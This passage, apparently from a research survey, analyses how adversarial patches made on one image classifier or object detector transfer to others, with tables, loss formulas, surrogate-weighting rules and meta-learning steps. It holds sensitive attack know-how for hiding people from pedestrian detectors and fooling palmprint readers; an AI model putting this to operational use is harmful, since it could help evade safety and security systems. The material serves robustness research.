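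Gtsrb-CNN largely withstood patches made on the other three classifiers, but patches made on Gtsrb-CNN fooled them. When Ji and colleagues printed some of the Gtsrb-CNN patches and photographed them at up to 1.5 metres, success rates were 43% to 52% on the other networks and 78.3% on Gtsrb-CNN itself. They had picked patches that transferred well, so these rates are probably higher than a typical patch would achieve. All four classifiers were trained on the same photographs, so training data is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. Ji and colleagues suggest that architecture does, but they tested only one network of this kind and cannot tell which part of its design matters.

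Dutta and Zhang's attack, IAP, makes patches that people can hardly see. It finds a textured region that also matters to the classifier's decision, then changes the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their base colour. The patches reached the target label on over 99% of ImageNet photographs with each of the four networks they were made on: ResNet-50, VGG16 and the two Swin transformers. Dutta and Zhang also tested the patches on SqueezeNet, two smaller ResNets and three other VGG networks, counting any wrong label as a success. They conclude that transfer depends on how similar the two architectures are and on the models' relative sizes. This agrees with the other results, but the networks differ in both respects at once, so the test cannot separate the two influences well. All six test networks are also convolutional, so the results do not show whether such a patch would fool a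 transformer it was not made on.

### Shared training data and exact pasting

Almost all of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, including Pintor and colleagues' "more data" group, whose models also used other images. If models trained on similar data share features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, these tests favour the attacker. A company may train its classifier on private photographs with its own list of labels. A patch that transfers perfectly between ImageNet models might be less effective against that classifier, and a patch made to produce "soap dispenser" cannot count as a targeted success if the classifier lacks that label. The traffic-sign test has the same limitation, since the surrogate and victim were always trained on the same signs.

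Apart from Brown and colleagues' app trial and Ji and colleagues' printed signs, the results above also come from patches pasted in by software, so no printer, lens or change of lighting altered the pixel values that the optimiser chose. Pintor and colleagues drew the test rotations and shifts from the same ranges as in training. They also kept the patch at a fixed size, so their figures do not show the effect of moving a camera closer or further away.

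### From classifiers to detectors

Kumar and Agarwal also pasted the classifier patches into COCO photographs and ran five object detectors on the patched images. They repeated the test with added noise, random errors in pixel values like those a camera sensor can produce. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | No patch | Patch | Patch and noise | Lost with patch | Further loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
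| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 3.26 | 12.73 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 3.28 | 17.54 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 4.38 | 12.79 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 3.02 | 15.85 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 4.15 | 15.97 |

Kumar and Agarwal take this as evidence that the attack transfers to a new task. But the patch alone removes only 8% to 9% of each detector's score, and a loss this uniform across five different designs is what we would expect if the patch only hid parts of objects. Without a control patch, there is no way to tell whether the pattern contributed anything. The small loss also fits Brown and colleagues' prediction that a detector would treat the rest of the picture normally.

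Between 74% and 84% of the total fall appears only once the noise is added. Kumar and Agarwal did not test noise without the patch, but Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, measured how much ordinary image corruption harms detectors. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity to images without patches. The average score of a Faster R-CNN on COCO fell by half, from 36.3 to 18.2. In Kumar and Agarwal's test, adding noise to the patched images lowered Faster R-CNN's remaining score by 38%. The two tests used different mixtures of corruption, and Michaelis and colleagues' average includes severe cases, but noise alone could plausibly account for all of that 38% drop.

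The classifier results give better evidence that noise helps the patch. When Kumar and Agarwal added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the patches' targeted success rose from 7.04% to 30.34% on ResNet-50 and from 11.74% to 38.88% on VGG-16. Noise alone would cause many errors, but it is unlikely to push so many images towards the label each patch was made to produce. More likely, the noise weakens the evidence for the real object, so a patch that was too weak to determine the prediction now does. On ViT-B/16, targeted success under the same noise was only 5.70%.

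## Patches made on object detectors: cross-detector tests

Patches made on classifiers lowered detectors' mAP by only 3 to 4 points in Kumar and Agarwal's test, so an attacker who wants to hide people normally optimises the patch on a detector. Such a patch has to suppress every candidate box that overlaps the person. YOLOv2 produces 2,000 candidates in total for a 640 × 640 pixel image, the size Wu and colleagues used.

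### A different loss for each detector

Detectors use different scores to filter candidates, so the attacker has to rewrite the loss for each type of detector. For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues attacked the first stage, which gives each candidate a general objectness score. If that stage proposes nothing, the second stage has nothing to classify. For YOLO models, they attacked the "person" score. Researchers also target different scores on the same detector. Cao and colleagues list earlier attacks that minimise the objectness score, the class score or the product of the two.

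Bayer and colleagues needed three versions of the loss for their 28 detectors. YOLOv7 has an objectness score $o_i$ for each candidate $i$. YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS (which came out of an automated search for architectures) and RT-DETR (a transformer) have only class scores, so the loss uses the person score $s_i$. YOLOv10 has two output heads. During training, one head may match several candidates to each object, while the other must match exactly one, which removes the need for non-maximum suppression. Normally only the one-to-one head runs after training, but the attack lowers the top score of both:

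$$L_{\text{v7}} = \max_i o_i, \qquad L_{\text{v8, v9, NAS, RT-DETR}} = \max_i s_i, \qquad L_{\text{v10}} = \max_i s_i^{\text{many}} + \max_j s_j^{\text{one}}$$

Bayer and colleagues compute the loss from the raw scores, before the sigmoid function maps them to the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the gradient large enough to be useful. At a raw score of 6, for example, the sigmoid has a slope of about 0.0025, so computing the loss after it would make the gradient about 400 times smaller.

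Because the loss changes with the surrogate, poor transfer has at least two possible causes. The surrogate may share few features with other detectors, or the loss may suit the surrogate badly and produce a patch that is weak even against the surrogate itself.

### YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Wu and colleagues made patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN. One version detects objects using features at a single resolution, and the other uses a feature pyramid, which combines features at several resolutions. The table gives average precision for "person", so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

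| Patch made on | Faster R-CNN, single resolution | Faster R-CNN, pyramid | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, single resolution | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, pyramid | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2 and pyramid Faster R-CNN together | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| Grey control patch | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
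| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

The YOLOv2 patch was the best or close to the best on all four victims. It did more damage to both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made on those models did. Wu and colleagues also report that patches made on several detectors at once did worse than YOLO patches. In the table, this is mainly true for YOLO victims. On Faster R-CNN, the patch made on two detectors was about level with the YOLOv2 patch and clearly better than the YOLOv3 patch.

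Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective on YOLO. This describes the single-resolution version of Faster R-CNN well, since its patch lowered YOLOv3 only 8 points further than a plain grey patch did. It describes the pyramid version less well, because that patch brought YOLOv2 down to 22.6, almost as low as YOLOv3's patch did. The features a detector uses may therefore matter as much as whether it has one stage or two. Differences in image size also confound the comparison. Wu and colleagues made the Faster R-CNN patches on images shrunk to 250 pixels on the shorter side and tested them at 800, because this gave stronger attacks, but used 640 pixels throughout for YOLO.

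One control, a crop with people and umbrellas from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, looks a little like the YOLOv2 patch. It did somewhat better than grey on YOLOv2 (43.4 against 48.0) but somewhat worse on the single-resolution Faster R-CNN (47.9 against 45.9), so a general resemblance to the patch is evidently not enough to reproduce its effect.

Wu and colleagues also retrained each detector from scratch. They report that all the patches transferred well to the retrained versions, but the YOLOv3 patch looks like an exception. It did 47.8 points more damage than a grey patch to the original YOLOv3, but only 21.4 points more to the retrained one. The YOLOv2 patch did 31.8 points more damage than grey to the retrained YOLOv3, so the retrained model was not simply harder to attack. The YOLOv3 patch had probably overfitted to the original model's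 weights.

These patches also substantially reduced the precision of six other detectors, including RetinaNet and two versions of Mask R-CNN, and of detectors trained on a different dataset.

### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

Bayer and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried every patch on every detector. RT-DETR was the only architecture outside the YOLO family. They started each patch as a 256-pixel square of random noise and optimised it for 100 rounds on the INRIA training photographs, randomly varying its size, colour, perspective and rotation. For the test, they pasted the patch at the centre of each person's bounding box, with sides three-quarters as long as the box's shorter side. They call the drop in mAP "relative" but do not divide it by the clean score.

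Patches made on YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 caused the largest drops across the other detectors. Larger surrogates usually produced more transferable patches than smaller ones in the same family, but size predicted transfer less reliably between families. Patches from RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the small models YOLOv8-n and YOLOv8-s transferred much worse than the rest. The ranking was similar on COCO photographs.

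Patches from almost every other family hurt YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did, except those from RT-DETR and the two small YOLOv8 models. YOLO-NAS evidently has weaknesses that other detectors share, but optimising a patch on it did not find them. Reliance on unusual features would not fully explain why its patches failed on other detectors, because those patches should then have worked well on YOLO-NAS itself, and other models' patches should have failed there. RT-DETR showed much the same pattern, though it resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better. An attacker using either model as a surrogate could therefore do badly, even against that same model.

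To investigate why some patches transferred better than others, Bayer and colleagues passed all 280 through the classifier Inception-v3 and compared the resulting features. The patches clustered by the detector family that had produced them, and those from RT-DETR and YOLOv8-s, which transferred badly, lay far from the centre. The YOLOv8-s patches had nearly the same distribution of red, green and blue values as the whole set, although their hue and saturation differed somewhat. The weak patches seem to differ from the rest more in shape and texture than in colour, but the analysis doesn't show which of these differences matter.

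The drop is measured from the clean score, so it includes the effect of covering part of the person. Noise patches had a negligible effect on the INRIA photographs and a much larger one on COCO. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the detectors' sensitivity to mid-grey comes from both padding and mosaic training, which joins several photographs into one and fills the gaps with grey. If so, the detectors may have learned to associate mid-grey with the absence of objects. The shade mattered less in the group's later work. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) put smaller grey squares on about half of the people in COCO photographs. Average precision for YOLOv10b fell from 0.59 to 0.52, with a standard deviation below 0.01 across eleven shades, so mid-grey can't have lowered precision much more than the other shades did.

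### Newer detectors

In that 2026 study, Bayer and colleagues made patches on YOLOv10b and tested them on 21 detectors from the YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and YOLOv12 families. The patches lowered the average score, by an amount that again depended on the surrogate. Some patches were made on a YOLOv10b that had already been trained to resist earlier patches. When that training used only the latest patches, patches made after one round of it lowered the scores of the 21 ordinary detectors more than patches made on the original YOLOv10b did. Further rounds did not make the patches steadily more effective. The researchers call the test "gray box" because all the detectors were trained on COCO.

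*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the same Fraunhofer institute, gives figures for the same four families. Its patterns look like splinter camouflage. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest of 256 seed points, and the optimiser moves only the points. The researchers made the patterns on YOLOv10b and covered the clothing of computer-rendered people with them. Across the detectors, average precision was on average 0.37 lower than with patterns that had the same colours but random seed points. On YOLOv10b, the drop was 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the colours, so the attack lost very little of its effect on other recent YOLO models. These patterns cover far more of the person than an ordinary patch does. When the team optimised them as square patches and pasted them into COCO photographs, YOLOv10b lost only 0.02 to 0.06.

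YOLOv9e was the most robust detector, with a drop of 0.18, followed by YOLOv12n with 0.27. YOLOv10s and YOLOv9s had the largest drops, 0.51 and 0.50. YOLOv12n's small drop is weaker evidence of robustness than that of YOLOv9e, a large model, because the smallest models in each family start about 20 points below the largest even with an unoptimised pattern. A model that falls from 0.50 to 0.25 loses the same share of its score as one that falls from 0.70 to 0.35, but its drop is 0.10 smaller.

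Patches made on old YOLO models do much worse on new ones. In *AdvSerial*, Huang and colleagues dressed rendered pedestrians in patterns and viewed them from above, as a street camera would. Six earlier patches, all made on YOLOv2, hid 40% to 69% of people from YOLOv2. The same patches left recall at 92% to 98% on YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n, so they hid hardly anyone. Their own pattern, also made on YOLOv2, lowered recall to 64% on YOLOv8n and 67% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92% on YOLOv12n. YOLOv2 and YOLOv12 are eight years apart and share little beyond the name and the one-stage design.

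Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report strong transfer among eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. The paper's text and table heading give different axes for the victim detectors, so the direction of each transfer is uncertain. Either way, mAP on the INRIA photographs was at most 44.25 for every combination, against a clean score that is 100 by construction. Patches transferred between YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 left mAP at 12.41 in one direction and 25.68 in the other. The figures for YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, which belong to different families, were not much higher, at 14.83 and 32.75. The paper shows no control patch, but noise patches left YOLOv2's score above 70 in tests by Thys and colleagues and in the T-SEA paper, so merely covering part of a person is unlikely to explain such low scores.

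The evidence on transformer detectors conflicts. Bayer and colleagues found that patches made on RT-DETR worked poorly against YOLO models. In *AdvSerial*, patches made on Deformable DETR, another transformer, succeeded on YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded on Deformable DETR between 16% and 62% of the time. The disagreement could come from differences in the two transformers' designs or from the size of the *AdvSerial* patterns, which cover about 85% of the body. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports strong transfer between variants of DETR and limited transfer to Faster R-CNN, but these results are for noise perturbations, not patches.

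None of these tables includes an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects the user names, even kinds absent from its training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) attacks two of them, Grounding DINO and GLIP, but it does so by tampering with how someone adapts the model to a new task, which a person holding a printed patch can't do. The tests above don't show whether a patch made to suppress a fixed "person" score would work less well on a detector that compares image regions with text, or would transfer through shared image features.

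### Which direction works better

Several teams have trained patches on each of YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN and tested them on the other, and they disagree about which detector is the better surrogate. Each figure in the table is the damage from the transferred patch divided by the damage from the victim's own patch. Damage is measured from the score with a grey patch for Wu and colleagues, and from the score with a random patch for Cao and colleagues. *DePatch* (2024), which trains patches to keep working when partly covered, gives no control for Faster R-CNN, so its damage is measured from the clean score.

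| Test | YOLOv2 patch on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN patch on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, single resolution | 116% | 27% |
| Wu and colleagues, pyramid | 108% | 68% |
| Cao and colleagues | 116% | 68% |
| *DePatch* | 58% | 81% |
| *DePatch*, version for tiling on clothes | 84% | 74% |

Wu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both found that YOLOv2 was a better surrogate than Faster R-CNN. In *DePatch*, Faster R-CNN was better until the researchers trained the patch on random crops of a repeating pattern so that it could cover a whole garment. YOLOv2 then became the better surrogate, although the detectors and photographs were the same. T-SEA's tests of an older method, described earlier, also favoured Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, this time over YOLOv3. Which detector makes the better surrogate therefore depends at least partly on how the attacker trains the patch, not only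 on the two architectures.

The *AdvSerial* results are a further reason for caution. In the paper's cross-detector matrix, YOLO patches succeeded on Faster R-CNN between 3.81% and 29.90% of the time, and Huang and colleagues attribute these low rates to mismatched architectures. But in another test in the same paper, their YOLOv2 pattern succeeded on Faster R-CNN 79.24% of the time, against about 6% for plain and noise patches. A difference in set-up may explain the gap between the two tests, but that gap is much larger than the architecture effect the matrix is meant to show.

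A figure above 100% means that a patch made on another model did better than the victim's own patch, so the victim's own patch was not the strongest possible. An optimiser can stop at a mediocre pattern on one detector and find a better one on another, which is a simpler explanation for these figures than asymmetry. Some of the apparently good transfer from YOLOv2 may only reflect that patches are easy to optimise on it.

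### Victim, method and surrogate

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the success of a patch attack depends more on the victim than on the surrogate. They made a patch on each of eight detectors and tested it on all eight, averaging over eight collections of photographs. The average mAP left after the attack ranged from 23 (YOLOv3-tiny) to 63 (YOLOv4) across victims, but only from 33 (YOLOv2) to 47 (YOLOv5) across surrogates. Random patches left every victim with an mAP between 80 and 88, so some detectors are more sensitive to the patterns themselves. On average, a detector's own patch reduced its mAP to 34, and a patch made on another detector reduced it to 42. Measured from the random-patch average of 83, a transferred patch kept about 84% of the effect. That figure is high, but Cao and colleagues designed their patches to transfer, and most of the detectors are old.

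*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) shows the same imbalance for three detectors that combine visible and infrared images of vehicles. The average success rate varied by 27 points across victims and by only 3 across surrogates.

The method used to make the patch also matters a great deal. In Cao and colleagues' tests of YOLOv2-made patches on Faster R-CNN, Thys and colleagues' patch left mAP at 74.70, while Cao and colleagues' own left it at 27.00, a difference of almost 48 points. When Cao and colleagues kept their own method and changed the surrogate, the scores on Faster R-CNN differed by less than 22 points. A study that compares surrogates with only one method may partly be measuring which surrogate suits that method.

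Which surrogate is best also depends on the metric. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the patch made on YOLOv2 was the strongest on five of the eight detectors by mAP. The patch made on SSD, another one-stage detector, was best on four of the eight by their strict rate, which requires a person to vanish completely, and the YOLOv2 patch was best only on YOLOv2 itself. An attacker trying to make a car miss a pedestrian might reasonably choose a different surrogate from the one with the best mAP results.

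A detector's family predicts transfer fairly well when the models are close in age. Patches made on YOLOv10b also work on YOLOv9, YOLO11 and YOLOv12, and the highest transfer rate that Huang and colleagues single out in *AdvSerial* is 87%, from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2. AdvTexture, an older clothing patch made on YOLOv2, was an exception in the *DePatch* tests. Against it, YOLOv3 still scored 87.98 and YOLOv5 90.72, while Faster R-CNN fell to 75.50.

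Bayer and colleagues found that patches made on larger models in a family transfer better, but this pattern does not extend to all detectors. Both Wu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues got better patches from YOLOv2, which has a 19-layer backbone, than from YOLOv3, which has a 53-layer one. That fits Demontis and colleagues' argument that simpler models make better surrogates, whereas the pattern within families is the opposite. Larger models in a family are usually also more accurate, and their patches may transfer better because the models have learned more of the features that other good detectors use. Nobody in these studies varied size while holding accuracy fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

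The evidence on head design is weaker. YOLOv10's loss attacks two heads at once, which is a little like using two surrogates that share a backbone, and this might help its patches transfer. But YOLOv9's patches also transfer well, and its loss uses a single maximum. YOLO-NAS patches transfer badly with the same form of loss as YOLOv9, so the loss formula can't be the whole explanation. Bayer and colleagues' detectors differ in head, backbone and training recipe. Isolating the head would require attaching different heads to the same backbone, training each version on the same photographs and making patches on all of them.

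## Training one patch on several models: ensembles and meta-learning

In ensemble training, an attacker optimises one patch against several surrogate models at once. Brown and colleagues did this in 2017, and Pintor and colleagues made their ten patches the same way. The linear example given earlier suggests that this helps transfer, although the gains shrink quickly with each added surrogate and closely related models contribute little. The attacker still has to choose the surrogates and how much weight to give each one.

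### Weighting the surrogates

With $M$ surrogates, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \mathcal{L}_m(p), \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m = 1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m(p)$ is the loss on surrogate $m$, averaged as before over images, positions and transformations. A high loss means that the surrogate still resists the patch.

The simplest rule is to weight every surrogate equally, as Pintor and colleagues did. Some surrogates may still influence the patch more than others, because different detectors need different losses, which may be on different scales. If one detector's loss is ten times as large as another's, its gradient will usually be much larger too, and that detector will largely determine the patch.

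A worst-case rule chooses the weights that are least favourable to the attacker:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p} \max_{\alpha} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \mathcal{L}_m(p) = \arg\min_{p} \max_{m} \mathcal{L}_m(p)$$

The two expressions are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss. At each step, the attacker therefore trains the patch against the surrogate it fools least. This keeps the attacker from neglecting a difficult surrogate, but one very resistant model can dominate the training. Practical versions shift the weights gradually. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, DOEPatch, that adjusts its weights within a framework of this kind.

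Their own method, AdvAD, also adapts the weights during training, but in the opposite direction. Every surrogate starts with weight $1/M$. At each iteration, AdvAD moves every weight against the gradient of the total loss. Because the total loss is a weighted sum, its derivative with respect to one weight is simply that surrogate's loss, so the update is

$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta\,\mathcal{L}_m$$

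where $\eta$ is a small step size. AdvAD then normalises the weights. The rule therefore takes most weight from the surrogates with the largest losses. Zhu and colleagues say they want to avoid focusing too much on such models.

As an example, suppose two surrogates have losses of 2 and 1, $\eta$ is 0.1, and normalisation divides each weight by the sum.

| Rule | Weight on surrogate with loss 2 | Weight on surrogate with loss 1 |
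|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case, exact | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst-case, one gradual step | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| AdvAD, one step | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| AdvAD, three steps | 0.18 | 0.82 |

If the losses stayed the same, a fourth AdvAD step would make the first weight negative. In real training the losses change, but not necessarily in a way that restores the balance. As a surrogate loses weight, the optimiser does less to lower its loss, so the loss stays high and the surrogate loses more weight. This is harmless if the loss is high only because of its scale, but if it is high because the surrogate is hard to fool, the rule shifts training away from the model on which the patch does worst.

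### AdvAD on a held-out detector

Zhu and colleagues used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They ran both detectors on the INRIA training photographs to locate objects, then pasted the patch at the centre of each object, scaled to the object's size. The loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss and adds the usual penalty on abrupt changes between pixels. They randomly flipped, rotated, recoloured and cropped the images, and blanked out a random square of the patch so that its effect would not depend on one small region.

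They tested the patch on photographs from COCO and Pascal VOC, so "cross-dataset" here means new photographs. Of the three detectors in the test, only SSD was held out. The table shows its mAP over all classes. Zhu and colleagues trained the T-SEA patch and the patch from AdvPatch, another earlier method, on YOLOv5 alone.

| Patch | Surrogates | SSD on COCO | SSD on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
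| Grey control | None | 56.89 | 49.30 |
| White control | None | 52.07 | 43.84 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 40.06 | 32.78 |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv5 | 37.47 | 28.84 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 32.08 | 26.31 |

AdvAD removed 20.0 points on COCO and 17.5 on Pascal VOC relative to the white control, while AdvPatch removed 14.6 and 15.0. AdvAD was clearly better on COCO but only a little better on Pascal VOC. Zhu and colleagues include the two surrogates in their averages, which therefore mix transfer with white-box success.

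AdvAD also differs from AdvPatch in its loss and image alterations, not just in the number of surrogates. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the adaptive weights with fixed ones, mAP rose by 0.10 points on SSD, from 32.08 to 32.18, and by 0.29 and 0.39 points on the two surrogates. Differences this small could be chance. Removing the blanked-out squares raised mAP on SSD to 33.10. Removing the classification loss lowered it to 30.29, so including that loss made transfer to SSD worse. None of these changes is large enough to explain AdvAD's 5.4-point lead over AdvPatch on COCO. The most likely causes are the second surrogate and the image alterations.

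Zhu and colleagues also trained the patch on other combinations of the same three detectors. The table gives mAP on COCO, with the held-out detector in bold.

| Surrogates | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, SSD | 33.09 | **33.87** | 21.00 |
| Faster R-CNN, SSD | **28.15** | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | **32.08** |
| All three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

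Including a detector in the ensemble did not guarantee a strong attack on it. The patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD did less damage to YOLOv5 than the patch trained only on Faster R-CNN and SSD. Adding SSD to the ensemble of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN lowered SSD's score by only 1.4 points, although the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD brought it down to 21.00. We would expect results like these if most of the weight shifted to one surrogate, but Zhu and colleagues do not report the weights. Different detectors may also require conflicting changes to the patch, which could produce these results too.

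They also tried the patch on trucks in the driving simulator CARLA and in print. They show example pictures from those trials but give no success rates.

### Held-out classifiers and palmprint readers

*TPatch* tests ensembles of image classifiers. Its patch is meant to do nothing until a sound signal disturbs the camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture in a particular way, and then to make the classifier give a chosen label. A trial counts as a success only if the patch does both, so the test is stricter than for an ordinary targeted patch.

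One study optimised a patch on VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 and another on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. It tested each patch digitally on the five classifiers outside that patch's ensemble: the three from the other family, plus Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. The VGG patch had an average success rate of 38% (range 32% to 49%), and the ResNet patch 46% (range 26% to 52%). On the models used to train them, the rates were about 95% and 91%, so the VGG patch kept roughly two-fifths of its success rate on the other classifiers and the ResNet patch about half.

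These rates are high for a targeted attack. Pintor and colleagues' patches, also made on three classifiers, produced the target label only 7.1% of the time on standard held-out models. The choice of label may explain part of the gap. In white-box tests on Inception-v3, *TPatch* reports success rates of more than 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus". *TPatch* did not test a patch made on a single classifier, so its results don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

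*CAAP* includes a test with twice as many surrogates. The targets are seven palmprint recognition models, which identify a person from the lines and ridges of the hand. Four are general-purpose networks and three (CompNet, CCNet and CO3Net) were designed for palmprints. The researchers made each patch on six models and tested it on the seventh, counting any wrong identity as a success. They compared their cross-shaped patch with a square version of similar area, an earlier cross-shaped attack called CSPA, and a baseline optimised with PGD, a standard gradient method.

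| Held-out model | PGD baseline | CSPA | CAAP, square | CAAP, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 22.17% | 43.75% | 91.03% | 92.97% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.17% | 83.67% | 96.15% | 96.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 73.52% | 84.75% | 83.47% | 85.30% |
| VGG-16 | 87.05% | 96.28% | 99.18% | 89.50% |
| CompNet | 12.22% | 96.98% | 60.98% | 98.71% |
| CCNet | 0.17% | 41.45% | 7.95% | 79.25% |
| CO3Net | 13.61% | 96.60% | 72.49% | 96.70% |

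The four methods average 34%, 78%, 73% and 91%. On CCNet, success ranged from 0.17% to 79.25% with the same six surrogates, so a large ensemble does not make up for an unsuitable patch. Shape seems to matter because palmprint models rely on long lines, and a cross interrupts more of them than a compact square does.

The baseline's 73.52% on ResNet-18 is surprising because, in the paper's white-box tests on three collections of palmprints, PGD patches optimised on ResNet-18 itself succeeded only 13% to 29% of the time. The optimiser evidently found poor patterns when it used that model alone. Several detector patches described earlier also did better against a victim model than the patch trained on that model. An ensemble may therefore help partly by steering the optimiser away from a bad solution, as well as by exposing features that the models share.

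The CAAP pattern is universal, but a small auxiliary network sets the patch's position, angle, size and brightness for each palm image, which would not be possible with a printed patch. In white-box tests, adding only this network to a basic version of the attack raised success on CompNet from 35.79% to 89.52%. The network probably also accounts for some of CAAP's advantage over the baseline in the held-out test.

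### More surrogates or more varied ones

None of these experiments varies the number and the diversity of the surrogates separately. A clean test would compare, say, three models from one family with three unrelated models on the same victims. The closest available comparison is between *TPatch* and the work of Pintor and colleagues, in which *TPatch*'s closely related surrogates did much better. But Pintor and colleagues' more varied set consisted of small or old networks, and they trained each patch on only 20 photographs, so the comparison is better evidence about the quality of the surrogates than about their diversity.

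AdvAD's results with pairs of detectors suggest that dissimilar surrogates help transfer. Adding the two-stage Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 lowered the held-out SSD's score to 32.08, compared with 37.47 for AdvPatch, which was trained on YOLOv5 alone. Adding SSD, a one-stage detector like YOLOv5, brought no benefit on the held-out Faster R-CNN, which scored 33.87, compared with 33.57 for AdvPatch. These are only two cases, and AdvPatch differs from AdvAD in other ways. A dissimilar surrogate can also weaken a patch, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, where adding Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 made the patch less effective on YOLO victims.

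*Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a larger pool of ten ImageNet classifiers, but with noise perturbations instead of patches. One held-out victim was an Inception-v3 trained to resist attacks. The pool included three closely related models, the ordinary Inception-v3 and two other hardened versions of it. Even so, one ordinary ensemble attack had a targeted success rate of 0.8% on this victim, while another, which also smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels, reached 39.6%. Against this victim, the smoothing made far more difference than having related models in the pool.

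Yuan and colleagues also varied how many models they attacked together at each step. Going from three to nine raised success on the most resistant held-out victim from 70.3% to 72.0%, and changed success on the others by at most 0.5 points. The attack always drew its models from the same pool of ten, with a new selection in each of 40 rounds, so the experiment did not test the effect of the total number of surrogates. The results suggest that an attacker with many surrogates can use a few at a time with little loss of success.

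Adding a second surrogate of a different design seems more worthwhile than adding several more of the same design, provided the new model is reasonably strong. The linear example predicts this too, but the direct evidence from patches is limited.

### How meta-learning works

In ordinary ensemble training, the loss depends only on how well the patch fools models that it is training on, whereas the attacker wants it to fool a model outside that set. Meta-learning is a family of methods for learning from many tasks how to do well on a new one, and it lets the attacker practise on models that are temporarily held out. One round has four steps:

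1. Draw some surrogates at random and split them into a meta-train set $A$ and a meta-test set $B$.
2. Copy the patch $p$ and take one or more ordinary steps against $A$. With a single step of size $a$, the copy becomes $p' = p - a\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(p)$.
3. Compute the loss of $p'$ on $B$, which played no part in the second step.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original patch, and discard the copy.

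The next round uses a new split. If a generator network produces the patch, the second and fourth steps change the generator's parameters instead of the pixels. Over many rounds, each surrogate may appear in both sets, but the process never uses the real victim.

A first-order approximation shows what this procedure favours:

$$\mathcal{L}_B(p') \approx \mathcal{L}_B(p) - a\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_A(p)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(p)$$

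The attacker can make the right-hand side small by lowering the loss on $B$ directly, or by finding a patch at which the gradients of $A$ and $B$ point the same way, so that a step that lowers the loss on one set also lowers it on the other. Demontis and colleagues measured this gradient alignment, and here it is a goal of the training.

If every surrogate's loss is linear in the patch, as in the linear example, meta-learning gains nothing over ensemble training with equal weights. Each loss then has the same gradient at $p'$ as at $p$, so the fourth step is an ordinary step against $B$, and averaging over random splits gives every surrogate the same weight. Any benefit over the ensemble must therefore come from the curvature of the losses.

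### Meta-learned noise and the cost of computing it

Yuan and colleagues applied this procedure to noise perturbations, making a separate one for each image. In each round, they drew six of their ten surrogates, took five or eight inner steps against five of them, and then took one step against the sixth. They added only that last step to the image. They did not differentiate through the inner steps, so each round took less computation than the exact calculation would.

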